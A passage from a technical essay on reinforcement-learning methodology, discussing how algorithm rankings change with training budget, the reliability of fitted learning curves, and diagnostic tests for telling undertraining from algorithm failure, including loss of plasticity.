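Korkmaz shows that such reversals exist for any number of features d. The proof gives the smaller set d^(1 − ε/2) features, where ε is any positive number, and chooses approximation errors that produce the reversal. The smaller set allows lower regret up to d^(2 + ε) episodes, and the larger set does beyond d^(2 + 4ε). With d = 100 and ε = 0.5, the smaller set has about 32 features. Its advantage is at least a factor of 2.4 up to 100,000 episodes, and the larger set's is at least a factor of 10 beyond 100 million (again ignoring constants and logarithms). The theorem doesn't specify where in between the order changes. Its wording includes short runs, but the proof needs at least about d² episodes, or 10,000 in this example.

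This shows that the best algorithm at a large budget need not be the best at a small one, contrary to a common assumption. It doesn't show that any two particular algorithms, such as PPO and SAC, will switch ranks.

One reason is that the regret bound describes the worst case. In the construction behind it, the agent starts in one of two separate groups of states. One group contains problems that the features represent exactly but that need many observations, and the other contains problems that the features represent badly. An Atari game may be much easier than either.

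The theorem also compares two classes of problems. For one class, some algorithm does well on every problem, while for the other, every algorithm does badly on at least one. Korkmaz interprets the classes as one environment described with different features, because they share the same transitions between states. But the theorem still doesn't compare two named algorithms on the same task. The features are also fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own, so d has no obvious value for DQN.

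Korkmaz concludes that an algorithm's long-run performance carries no relevant information about how it will do with little data. The theorem doesn't support a claim that strong. A ranking from long training can fail to hold with little data in some cases and still be a useful guide in most, and only experiments on real algorithms can show how often it fails.

### Atari at 100,000 steps and 200 million frames

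Atari researchers use two standard budgets, counted in different units. The short benchmark allows 100,000 environment steps, and the long one allows 200 million frames. Since the agent normally repeats each action for four frames, the long budget is 50 million steps, or 500 times the short one. The units are easy to mix up. Obando-Ceron and colleagues, in a footnote explaining them, give the long budget as 500,000 actions instead of 50 million.

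Korkmaz trained seven DQN-style algorithms at both budgets. One was the dueling network from 2016, which separately estimates how good a situation is and how much better or worse each action is than the alternatives. Three others, C51, QRDQN and IQN, are distributional: they learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only its average. According to Korkmaz, a distributional algorithm was the strongest at 200 million frames when work on the short benchmark began. Researchers therefore compared their new methods with distributional agents such as Rainbow (the baseline in the SimPLe dispute) and left out the dueling network.

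These are human-normalized scores after 100,000 steps, with standard errors:

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 ± 0.006 | 0.292 ± 0.006 | 0.076 ± 0.004 |
| C51 | 0.094 ± 0.008 | 0.311 ± 0.020 | 0.027 ± 0.002 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 ± 0.004 | 0.217 ± 0.010 | 0.019 ± 0.003 |
| IQN | 0.053 ± 0.006 | 0.205 ± 0.012 | 0.009 ± 0.001 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 ± 0.018 | 0.317 ± 0.020 | 0.034 ± 0.004 |

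The dueling network's median score was more than twice that of any other algorithm. C51 and Double DQN had slightly higher means, though both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The dueling network also had the highest 20th-percentile score, so its advantage was on games with typical or low scores, while C51 probably owed more of its mean to a few very high scores. Someone who cares about the typical game could reasonably call the dueling network the best algorithm at this budget, but the evidence doesn't support that claim for the average score.

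Korkmaz reports that the algorithms ranked differently under the two budgets. The main text presents the longer runs as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so the evidence for this change is less precise than the short-run results. In a longer version of the paper, Korkmaz adds that the distributional algorithms needed orders of magnitude more steps to match the scores the dueling network had reached.

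Korkmaz's explanation is that a distribution takes more data to learn than an average. C51 describes the return of each action with probabilities for 51 possible values. Learning k probabilities to within an error of ε takes on the order of k/ε² samples, and if two actions differ in value by only ε, an error of that size can make the worse one look better. But the agent chooses actions by their average return, which can be nearly right even when the estimated distribution is wrong in many ways. The argument therefore shows only that distributional algorithms could be slower.

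### One paper's settings for every baseline

For the short runs, Korkmaz gave all the baselines the hyperparameters from the paper that introduced DrQ, which makes the comparison with DrQ more direct. But DrQ is a dueling network trained on randomly altered copies of the screen images, so its settings were chosen for an algorithm very similar to one of the baselines, the dueling network. C51 or IQN might have done better with settings of their own.

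Some evidence suggests that the effect is limited. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that good settings mostly carried over between DER, which is distributional, and a version of DrQ, which isn't. But they also found some strong differences, and both agents, unlike C51 and IQN, had been designed for the short benchmark.

A larger problem is that the long runs used different settings from the short ones. This is sensible, because good settings for 100,000 steps are often poor for long runs, but it means the results at the two budgets don't lie on the same learning curves. The ranking could have changed because of the longer training, the new settings, or both. To separate these effects, a researcher could train each algorithm at both budgets with both sets of settings.

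Korkmaz's most practical finding doesn't depend on the long runs. The original DrQ paper reported a score 82% higher than DER's but never compared DrQ with the plain dueling network it extends. DrQ's reported score is only 11% higher than that network's. The dueling network, in turn, scores 15% higher than a later reimplementation of DrQ evaluated with more careful statistics. The two published scores for DrQ therefore differ by about 28%, which is more than either differs from the dueling network's score. It remains unclear whether DrQ's altered images help at all in this setting, and the obvious way to find out is to run the network with and without them, using the same code and many seeds.

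### Two curves that cross

A ranking change is easier to study when each learning curve has a simple formula. Khatri and colleagues use the S-shaped curve introduced in the first section for the reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after compute C. As before, R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, M the compute at the halfway point and B the steepness. Doubling M doubles the compute needed to reach any given score. Reaching 90% of the gain from R₀ to A takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10% if B = 1, and 9 times as much if B = 2.

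Suppose two methods both have R₀ = 0 and B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 1, and the slow one has a ceiling of 0.8 and a midpoint of 4. Their curves simplify to 0.6C/(C + 1) and 0.8C/(C + 4), which are equal when 0.6(C + 4) = 0.8(C + 1), so they cross at C = 8.

| Compute | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
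| 8 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

At C = 1 the fast method's score is almost twice as high, which supports a fixed-budget claim but not a ceiling claim.

For two such curves in general, the crossing point is

C = (A₁M₂ − A₂M₁) / (A₂ − A₁),

with subscript 1 for the fast method. The closer the ceilings, the later the crossing. If the slow method's ceiling were 0.65 instead of 0.8, the curves would cross at C = 35, and few researchers would train for long enough to see it.

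Khatri and colleagues found real pairs of this kind while training an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. One pair differed in how long the model's answers could be, and the other in how many answers went into each update.

| Setup | Midpoint M (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (14,000 tokens, batch of 768) | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
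| Larger batch (2,048) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

Both changes raised the ceiling, but training took more than four times as long to reach the halfway point. When each fitted curve overtakes the standard one depends on the starting score, R₀. For longer answers, this happens at about 35,000 GPU-hours if R₀ is 0.3 and about 50,000 if R₀ is 0. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the length of most of the comparisons, the standard setup would still be ahead by about 7 percentage points with R₀ = 0.3.

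Three repeated runs of the standard setup gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues use 0.02 as a margin of error, so a difference of 0.035 is probably real. With longer training, the run with longer answers overtook the standard one, which supports this.

The advantage of the larger batch appeared sooner on tests from outside the training data. Small-batch runs stopped improving on those tests early, while their scores on held-out training problems were still rising. So the point at which a ranking changes can also depend on the test.

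### Why the start of a curve doesn't fix its ceiling

A researcher who can't afford 50,000 GPU-hours might hope to fit the formula to a short run and read off A. Early in training this is impossible, for a reason visible in the formula. When C is far below M, the term (M/C)^B is much larger than 1, so

R(C) − R₀ ≈ [(A − R₀) / M^B] × C^B.

The data can determine the exponent B and the number in brackets, but not A and M separately, because a higher ceiling A with a suitably later midpoint M gives the same number.

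With R₀ = 0 and B = 1, a method with a ceiling of 0.4 and a midpoint of 4 scores almost the same at low compute as one with a ceiling of 0.8 and a midpoint of 8, because the ratio of ceiling to midpoint is 0.1 for both. At C = 0.4, they score 0.036 and 0.038. Khatri and colleagues evaluate with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, and at such low scores the sampling noise would be about as large as this difference. At C = 40, the scores are 0.36 and 0.67.

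The ceiling can only be estimated from how the curve bends as it levels off, so training only to the middle of the curve is not enough. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the middle of an S-curve is almost a straight line. Its slope at the midpoint is (A − R₀)B/4, so a curve with a high ceiling and a gentle rise can have the same slope there as one with a low ceiling and a steep rise. Even when R₀ is known, the line's height and slope are only two numbers, which can't determine the three unknowns A, B and M.

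Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into this problem with language models trained to play chess. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and learned first from human games, then from reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs covered only the part of the curve before it levels off. Shen and colleagues therefore gave up on estimating ceilings and fitted

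R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref),

where R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. This log-linear fit has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail, since no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles.

They compared ways to split a fixed amount of compute between learning from human games first and reinforcement learning afterward, and the ranking changed with the budget. At small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the compute on human games, because reinforcement learning improved a weak starting model very little. As the budget grew, it became better to stop learning from human games earlier. For models with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

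That result applies when the model gets one attempt at each puzzle. When models got 16 attempts and needed only one success, reinforcement learning added little for the larger ones, and more training on human games was often better.

Straight lines can still forecast a crossing. Suppose one method is 6 points ahead and gains 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute, while its rival gains 11. The rival closes 3 points of the gap with each tenfold increase, so it catches up after two, at 100 times the current compute. The forecast is very sensitive to the slopes. Catching up would take 1,000 times the current compute if the slopes differed by 2 points instead of 3, and about 32 times if they differed by 4.

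### Which choices moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their experiments, including 100,000 for a single run. In the first of two main stages, they started from a baseline similar to GRPO and changed one design choice at a time. These runs mostly lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, though stable variants ran somewhat longer. In the second stage, they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

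| Design choice | Effect when added to the baseline | Effect in the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | similar ceiling |
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO loss | much higher ceiling | similar ceiling, faster |
| Leaving out problems whose answers all earn the same reward | higher ceiling | similar ceiling |
| Sending new weights to the answer generators continuously | similar ceiling, much faster | similar ceiling, faster |
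| Different ways of scaling the advantages | little effect | similar ceiling |

When the policy has changed a token's probability too much, DAPO's loss gives that token no gradient, while CISPO's loss still uses the token but caps its weight.

Several choices that raised the ceiling in the first stage mattered much less in the second, where all the variants had ceilings within the 0.02 margin. One explanation is that the changes fix overlapping problems. For example, higher precision corrects small mismatches between the probabilities computed during generation and during training. DAPO's loss is very sensitive to these mismatches, so the fix helps a lot there and less once CISPO replaces it. Whether a design choice affects the ceiling or only the speed can therefore depend on the rest of the algorithm. It can also depend on the model, since the precision fix still helped a much larger model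 trained with the full recipe.

The second-stage estimates are also more trustworthy because the runs were longer. Under the fitted values for the standard setup, a run makes about 70% of its eventual gain by 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. The first-stage fits also excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and evaluations came only every 150 or so, which left about 17 points for estimating three parameters.

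The paper isn't fully consistent about whether continuous weight updates affect the ceiling. The main text describes the ceilings with and without them as similar, but an appendix lists them among the few choices that shift the ceiling. Any difference is small compared with the gain in speed.

Answer length, batch size and model size clearly affected the performance ceiling as well as the speed of training. A larger model, in which only some of the weights are active for each token, had a fitted ceiling of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the smaller one. It outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

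A method can also fail to reach its fitted ceiling. The original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a GRPO recipe did so after 6,000. In both cases, a growing share of answers ran past the length limit and were cut off. An S-curve can only rise or level off, so fitting one to the earlier data could not have predicted the collapse. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of cut-off answers, because training usually became unstable when that share reached 10% to 15%.

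### Settings that change with the budget

If a larger batch is better only at large budgets, a batch size tuned in a short run will be too small for a long one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examines this on Craftax, a demanding survival game, and finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate each follow a power law in training compute. Each lies close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

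As an invented example, if the best model size grows with the square root of compute, the best model for a budget 100 times as large is 10 times as large. A researcher who compares a small and a large network at the small budget will correctly find that the small one is better, but would be wrong to keep it for the long run. Because the best size changes regularly with compute, the researcher can use a few short experiments at different budgets to predict the right size for a long one. The study used its fitted laws to choose settings for a much larger training run, which reached 54.0% on Craftax, the best result so far.

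To compare two algorithms, a researcher can find good settings for both at each of several budgets and measure the gap in performance. This is probably better than extending a single curve. If the gap shrinks steadily as the budget grows, the ranking may change at a larger budget.

### How far fitted curves can be trusted

Khatri and colleagues tested their extrapolations by continuing to train. In their largest run, they fitted the S-curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, and its scores closely followed the predicted curve.

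The prediction succeeded, but it started late in the curve. According to the fitted values for the larger batch, the model had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000. For the 16,000-hour runs, the researchers fitted the first 8,000 hours, by which point the standard setup had made about 90% of its gain. The tests show that the formula describes how a curve levels off, but not that anyone can use it to predict the ceiling from the first tenth of the curve.

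The choice of formula matters even with a lot of data. Researchers usually fit a power law, R(C) = A − D/C^B, to language-model pretraining. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Without the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, it predicted 0.74. The S-curve predicted 0.645 in both cases.

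Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test that also included tasks unlike the training problems. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and on a mixture of mathematics and programming. They fitted an S-curve and a log-linear curve to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

The predictions were close to the later scores in mathematics but less reliable in programming and planning. Scores averaged over five tests were easier to predict than scores on single tests.

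Neither the log-linear curve nor the S-curve was consistently better at predicting later scores. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving at a nearly constant rate per doubling of compute, as in the log-linear fit. The model trained on the mixture began to level off, so the S-curve was more accurate for it on most tests. The two curves were almost identical over the first 200 steps, so the quality of the fit would not have shown which one to use.

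The fitted ceilings were unstable. For the mathematics-only model, the estimated ceiling on MATH500, a collection of 500 competition problems, was 1.0, the highest value that the fitting procedure allowed. The most revealing case is the model trained on the mixture and tested on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It scored 29.4% before training and 36.7% after 200 steps. Two S-curve fits to the same scores gave very different ceilings:

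| Measure of compute | Fitted ceiling | Further gain after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 48.5% | 11.8 points |
| Training steps | 38.0% | 1.3 points |

The two measures are closely related, since the time per step grew only gradually as answers got longer. Yet one fit implies that most of the improvement is still to come, while the other implies that training is nearly finished. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn that these values don't establish long-run ceilings.

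A forecast that holds for twice the compute is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but many ranking changes happen beyond that range. In the invented example, the fast method is still ahead when compute doubles from 2 to 4, and the curves don't cross until 8.

Averages over many tasks may allow longer forecasts. *EdgeBench* (2026) follows five models as they learn from experience on 134 tasks over 12 hours. S-curves fitted to the early part of the average score predicted the rest to within one percentage point. The fit worsened steadily as fewer tasks were averaged, and the pattern was no longer clear on single tasks. Similarly, a mean over seeds can rise smoothly even though each run improves in sudden jumps. The data can therefore support a forecast that one algorithm will overtake another on average, but be of little use for predicting when, or whether, it will do so on a particular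 task.

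## Telling undertraining from failure of the algorithm

A low score may mean that the agent needs more training, or that more training won't help. Researchers most often face this question with one algorithm on one task, where fitted curves are least reliable. A few tests can usually narrow it down, and the first two use only curves the researcher already has.

Here, an algorithm fails on a task if its performance stays poor however long it trains, even with settings that suit the task. Experiments can rule out other explanations for poor performance, but they can't prove failure, because performance could always jump with more training.

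### Seven explanations for a low score

- Too few steps: the agent is learning normally but hasn't collected enough data.
- Too few updates: the agent could have learned more from the data it has.
- Bad settings: for example, a learning rate that suits another task.
- A bug: the program doesn't carry out the algorithm correctly, or passes it the wrong observations or rewards.
- Failed exploration: the agent almost never finds the reward it should learn from.
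- Instability: the agent loses what it has learned, or its value estimates diverge.
- A real ceiling: the algorithm can't do better on this task, like the maze learner in the previous section that keeps one value per block of cells.

The table shows what each explanation usually predicts.

| Explanation | Slope at the end | Individual runs | Task the algorithm is known to solve | More updates per step | New learning rate | Longer run |
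|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | rising | similar, all rising | solved | small gain | small gain | clear gain |
| Too few updates | rising slowly | similar, all low | solved at the usual ratio | clear gain | higher rate may help | slow gain |
| Bad settings | any | usually all poor | solved with that task's settings | unpredictable | often a clear gain | little gain |
| Bug | usually flat | usually all poor | below published scores | little change | little change | little change |
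| Failed exploration | flat | some succeed, others stay near the minimum | solved | no change | little change | sudden jumps in a few runs |
| Instability | falling or jagged | drops at different times | often solved | worse | lower rate helps | more drops |
| Real ceiling | flat | similar, all level | solved | no change | no change | no change |

Two explanations can hold at once, producing mixed results. Loss of plasticity, in which long training damages a network's ability to learn, has no row of its own in the table. It can look like instability or a real performance ceiling, so it needs a separate test.

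### The slope at the end

A researcher can check whether training stopped too early by fitting a straight line to the last fifth of each run's curve. Each slope counts as one observation, because neighboring points on a curve aren't independent.

Suppose five runs end with slopes of 30, 40, 48, 55 and 62 points per 100,000 steps. The mean is 47 and the standard error 5.6, which gives a 95% interval of about 31 to 63. The runs were still improving when they stopped, so the final score understates what the algorithm can do. The slope doesn't show how far the improvement would continue.

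In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train an agent to defend a simulated network of 13 computers against an intruder. They tested a popular library's default settings and three variants that each changed only the learning rate, the discount factor or the width of the probability band. They trained each version 20 times, for 2.5 million steps each time.

The default version and the one with a different band had roughly leveled off by 2.0 to 2.5 million steps. The other two were still improving, and their results varied more between runs. Their scores at 2.5 million steps therefore support a claim about performance at that budget, but don't show which settings are best in the long run.

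The same plot could mislead in another way at 500,000 steps, where the upper edge of the confidence band made the version with the changed learning rate look second best, although its mean was lower. The risk of mistaking a lucky result for a typical one came from too few runs, not too little training.

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. In 28 of them, nothing showed that training had leveled off, and another 19 gave only partial evidence. A reader of those 47 papers can't tell whether a weak baseline had finished learning.

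A learning curve that is still rising when training ends is stronger evidence of undertraining than a flat one is of algorithm failure. Many PPO implementations lower the learning rate steadily to zero over the planned budget, so the curve flattens at the end whether or not the agent could still improve.

### Slow learning or a mix of successes and failures

A mean score can be low because every run learns slowly, or because some runs fail outright, as some of PPO's did on pendulum-swingup. If only some runs fail, the algorithm can solve the task but often doesn't start learning.

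If most runs fail, it matters whether they are still searching or permanently stuck. Suppose each unsuccessful run has the same probability q of finding the solution in every further block of training. After k blocks, the expected share of successful runs is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each run that has not yet succeeded has a probability q = 0.3 of succeeding in the next block of training, the expected share of successful runs is 30% after one block, 66% after three and 97% after ten. If the runs that are unsuccessful after the first block have stopped exploring, the share stays at 30%.

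The formula fits an experiment in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) surprisingly well. The agent must steer a fire engine across an eight-by-eight grid without entering a burning cell. It uses simple Q-learning, which stores values in a table rather than a neural network. Liu and David's software generated a curriculum of six increasingly difficult maps, ending with the target map. For comparison, they generated 30 random sequences of six maps and trained one agent on each sequence.

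| Steps per map | Random sequences | Same sequences, sorted by difficulty | Generated curriculum | Target map only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 47% | 43% | 100% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 63% | 100% | 0% |

The entries are success rates on the target map. The rates for the random sequences correspond to 3, 14 and 19 of the 30 agents, as we would expect if each agent either always or never reaches the goal.

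The curriculum's lead over the random sequences shrank from 90 percentage points to 37 as the budget grew. If 10% of agents succeed with the shortest budget and the chance of success stays constant over each further period of that length, the formula predicts 41% success with five times the budget and 65% with ten times, close to the observed 47% and 63%. The match is partly luck, because 3 successes out of 30 give only a rough estimate of q, but it suggests that many agents failed because they were undertrained. At the same rate, 95% would succeed with about 28 times the shortest budget. The experiment therefore shows that the curriculum works much faster, but it can't show that random sequences would have a lower success rate with enough training.

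Agents trained only on the target map never succeeded. Their average return was 0, which is consistent with avoiding the fire but never finding the goal. Ten times as much training made no difference, so the algorithm itself seems to have failed here, whereas the results for the random sequences look like undertraining.

### A task the algorithm is known to solve

The next test usually needs only a little new training. The researcher runs the same program on a task with published learning curves. If five runs fall clearly short of those curves, the likely causes are a bug or a changed setting, and extending the original run makes no sense yet.

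The known task should resemble the new one. CartPole has two discrete actions, so running the algorithm on it doesn't test the code that handles continuous joint torques. Even success on a well-chosen task can't rule out a bug in the new environment, such as a reward with the wrong sign. Running someone else's implementation of the algorithm on the new task can help find such a bug.

An easier version of the new task is often even more informative, because it distinguishes failed exploration from a real limit of the algorithm. In Liu and David's experiment, the Q-learning agent never solved the target map when trained on it alone, but did after training on the full generated curriculum. Its value table could therefore represent a solution, but the agent had trouble finding one. A curriculum of only the two hardest maps failed, so the easier version has to be easy enough.

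The curriculum also gave the agent six rounds of exploration, because the agent returned to fully random actions whenever it moved to a new map. Training on the target map alone with the same resets would show how much of the benefit came from the easier maps.

### More updates or a new learning rate

For an off-policy algorithm, the researcher can keep the number of environment steps fixed and make more updates, for example four times as many. If the score clearly rises, the agent had been learning too little from its data. A drop is harder to interpret, because many updates can destabilize training. Recording the value estimates helps, since estimates far above the highest possible return show that the extra updates caused a new problem.

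This test is more limited with PPO, which soon discards its data. Doubling the passes over each batch from 10 to 20 doubles the updates, but the later passes train the policy on actions it might no longer choose.

Testing a new learning rate requires complete runs at the original budget. Testing two rates, one a third of the current value and one three times it, takes six runs at three runs each. If the lower rate removes sudden drops in performance, the original rate was probably too high. If the higher rate speeds up every run without making it unstable, the original was too low. As with any tuning, the researcher should then rerun the best rate on fresh seeds.

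Other settings can cause a failure that no learning rate fixes. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examined PPO on problems that language models solve with long chains of reasoning. With common settings, performance fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter. One of those settings, λ = 0.95, came from PPO's use in simulated control and Atari games.

PPO estimates each action's advantage by adding up the value network's later prediction errors. An error k actions later has weight λ^k (ignoring the discount). With λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.6 after ten actions, 0.006 after 100 and practically zero after 1,000. In a language model each token is an action, so a reward at the end of a long answer has almost no direct effect on the early tokens. Their advantage estimates depend on the value network instead, and the paper traces the collapse to bias in that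 network's predictions. Changing how PPO learns and uses these predictions prevented the collapse, so anyone comparing algorithms with the inherited settings would have wrongly blamed PPO itself.

### Traps in a longer run

Extending a run is the most direct test of undertraining, but simply raising the step limit can change the algorithm.

Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero:

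rate at step t = starting rate × (1 − t/T),

where T is the planned budget. An agent that has finished its 100,000 steps has a learning rate of zero, so continuing from there teaches it nothing. If the researcher starts again with T set to a million, the rate at step 100,000 is still 90% of its starting value. The new run may then score lower at that point than the old one did, because a high learning rate keeps the policy changing. A fair extension uses a constant rate or compares complete runs, each with a schedule matched to its own budget. Schedules that reduce random exploration need the same care.

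The replay memory can also change the outcome of an extended run. A memory with room for 100,000 steps keeps everything from a run of that length, but by step 200,000 it has overwritten all of the original data, including any rare successes. If a researcher saves the network but not the memory, the resumed agent starts by training heavily on a few new steps. It is safest to save the network, the optimizer's internal state and the memory together.

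Undertraining is hardest to tell from failure when performance stays flat before it jumps. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write programs for a puzzle game in an unfamiliar programming language. Before training, the model solved none of the problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Plain GRPO made no progress because every answer earned zero reward, so none scored higher than the others in its group.

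The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 training steps, with almost no program passing every test. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

On a plot from 0 to 100%, plain GRPO and the first 450 steps after the switch look equally flat, but counting the correct answers distinguishes them. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 in all, so a success rate of 0.5% means about four correct programs per step, which GRPO can learn from. Without any correct programs, a longer run will help only if the model happens to write one.

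*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that helps explain such plateaus. It analyzes a small network, similar to a language model, that has to apply a chain of operations in the right order and is rewarded only if the final result is correct. The network can learn short chains directly, but beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so the network barely learns from long chains alone.

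Training on a mixture of lengths can solve this, because skill on shorter chains makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady when each length is only modestly greater than the last, but when the lengths are far apart, the reward stays flat for a long time before it jumps. In experiments with multiplication problems, large gaps in difficulty delayed the jump in some cases and caused plateaus that never ended in others. One test is therefore to add problems of intermediate difficulty. If the jump then comes much sooner, the plateau came from the choice of training problems.

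However, occasional reward isn't always enough for a model to learn. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies training problems that a model solves occasionally throughout training without getting better at them, even though it improves smoothly on others that were just as hard at first. If the success rate stays above zero but never rises, a longer run is less likely to help than the occasional successes suggest.

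An early rise can also mislead. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs mostly taught language models to format their answers properly. Longer training added a smaller gain in reasoning for models with room to improve. A researcher who stops after the first quick rise may therefore be comparing how fast two algorithms teach formatting.

### Runs that fail only after a long time

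A longer run can also reveal problems that a short one hides. *Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies based on flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in several stages. The researchers varied how much the training emphasized the noisier stages. In one experiment they extended runs from the usual 60 million steps to 240 million, with three runs per setting.

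On Walker, a two-legged running task, two of the three runs with the strongest emphasis on noisy stages diverged, one after about 148 million steps and the other after 235 million. Neither divergence would have appeared in a study that ended at 60 million steps. The other three settings kept the same order at all four budgets tested.

On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, one of two settings was ahead at 60 and 200 million steps and the other at 120 and 240 million. With three runs each, these changes in the lead could easily be chance. In a larger pool of runs, the two settings averaged 184 and 193.

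Ma and colleagues summarize each run by its highest evaluation so far, which can never fall. A run that diverges keeps the score from its best moment, so a plot of these scores would not show the failure. The researchers avoided this problem by leaving the unstable setting out of the ranking and reporting the divergence separately.

### Loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when it becomes worse at learning from new data. Forgetting is different: the network gets worse at things it has already learned. In reinforcement learning the data keep changing as the policy improves, so an agent whose network can no longer adapt may stop improving well below the score the algorithm could otherwise reach.

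The effect is easiest to see without reinforcement learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish two kinds of image in each of a long series of tasks. The tasks didn't get harder. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little or no better than a linear model. Exploration can't explain the decline because the networks didn't choose their own data.

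The researchers then trained PPO on the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, for 50 million steps in an environment that never changed. Averaged over 30 runs, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. A comparison at 3 million steps would have shown PPO near its best, while one at 20 million would have suggested that it couldn't do the task.

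In the failing networks, most units had become dormant, the remaining ones were less diverse, and the weights had kept growing. The best remedy combined a slight penalty on large weights with continual backpropagation, which gives a tiny fraction of little-used units new random weights at each update. The penalty alone reduced the damage but kept the weights too small for the agent to settle on good behavior.

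*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in long runs with default settings, PPO's performance declined gradually on some MuJoCo tasks and did not decline on others. On the affected tasks, limiting the size of the weights allowed PPO to keep improving. The decline therefore came at least partly from how the network was trained, and PPO can score higher on those tasks than the default version did at the end of its run.

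### Testing whether a plateau comes from lost plasticity

To find out whether a stalled agent has lost plasticity, a researcher could give it a new network and see if it improves. But new random weights would also change its behavior and therefore its exploration. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, found a way around this. They freeze the old network f, create a new random network g, and keep a frozen copy g₀ of its starting weights. The agent then uses

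f(x) + g(x) − g₀(x),

and trains only g. At first g and g₀ cancel exactly, so the agent behaves as before. It also has the same number of trainable weights as before. In practice, the method replaces only the last layers of the network.

The researchers applied it to Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. Four games show what the test can reveal:

| Game | Before the change | After the change | Likely explanation |
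|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | score had stopped rising | final return doubled | severe loss of plasticity |
| Space Invaders | score was rising more slowly | faster improvement late in training | gradual loss of plasticity |
| Assault | score had stopped rising | no difference | failed exploration |
| Robotank | score was still rising | no difference | no plasticity problem |

Assault changes at a score of about 2,800, when the agent has to start using an action that was useless until then. Phoenix and Assault had similar flat curves, but only the Phoenix agent benefited when it could learn more easily.

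Nikishin and colleagues describe lost plasticity as the most likely explanation for the gains, but not a proven one. With three runs per game, the result for any single game is very uncertain. Their summary of all 57 games uses the best of three starting times for the new network, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Across games, the benefit grew with the learning rate and the number of updates per step, and shrank with larger networks. Lost plasticity is therefore one of the first explanations to consider when a researcher raises the update ratio and sees a plateau.

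A more direct measurement uses a copy of the network, so it doesn't disturb the agent. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add random offsets to the network's current outputs and train the copy for a fixed number of updates to match these new targets. They define plasticity as

(error before − error after) / error before.

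A value of 1 means that the copy removed all of the error, and 0 means that it removed none.

They used this probe on SAC during million-step runs on three simulated-control tasks with added noise. Plasticity fell most early in the runs, so even short comparisons can suffer from the loss. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest. In the most difficult noisy settings, the main problem was unstable value estimates. Plasticity injection is a poor remedy for those because it is designed to preserve the agent's existing predictions, so a full reset is a better test.

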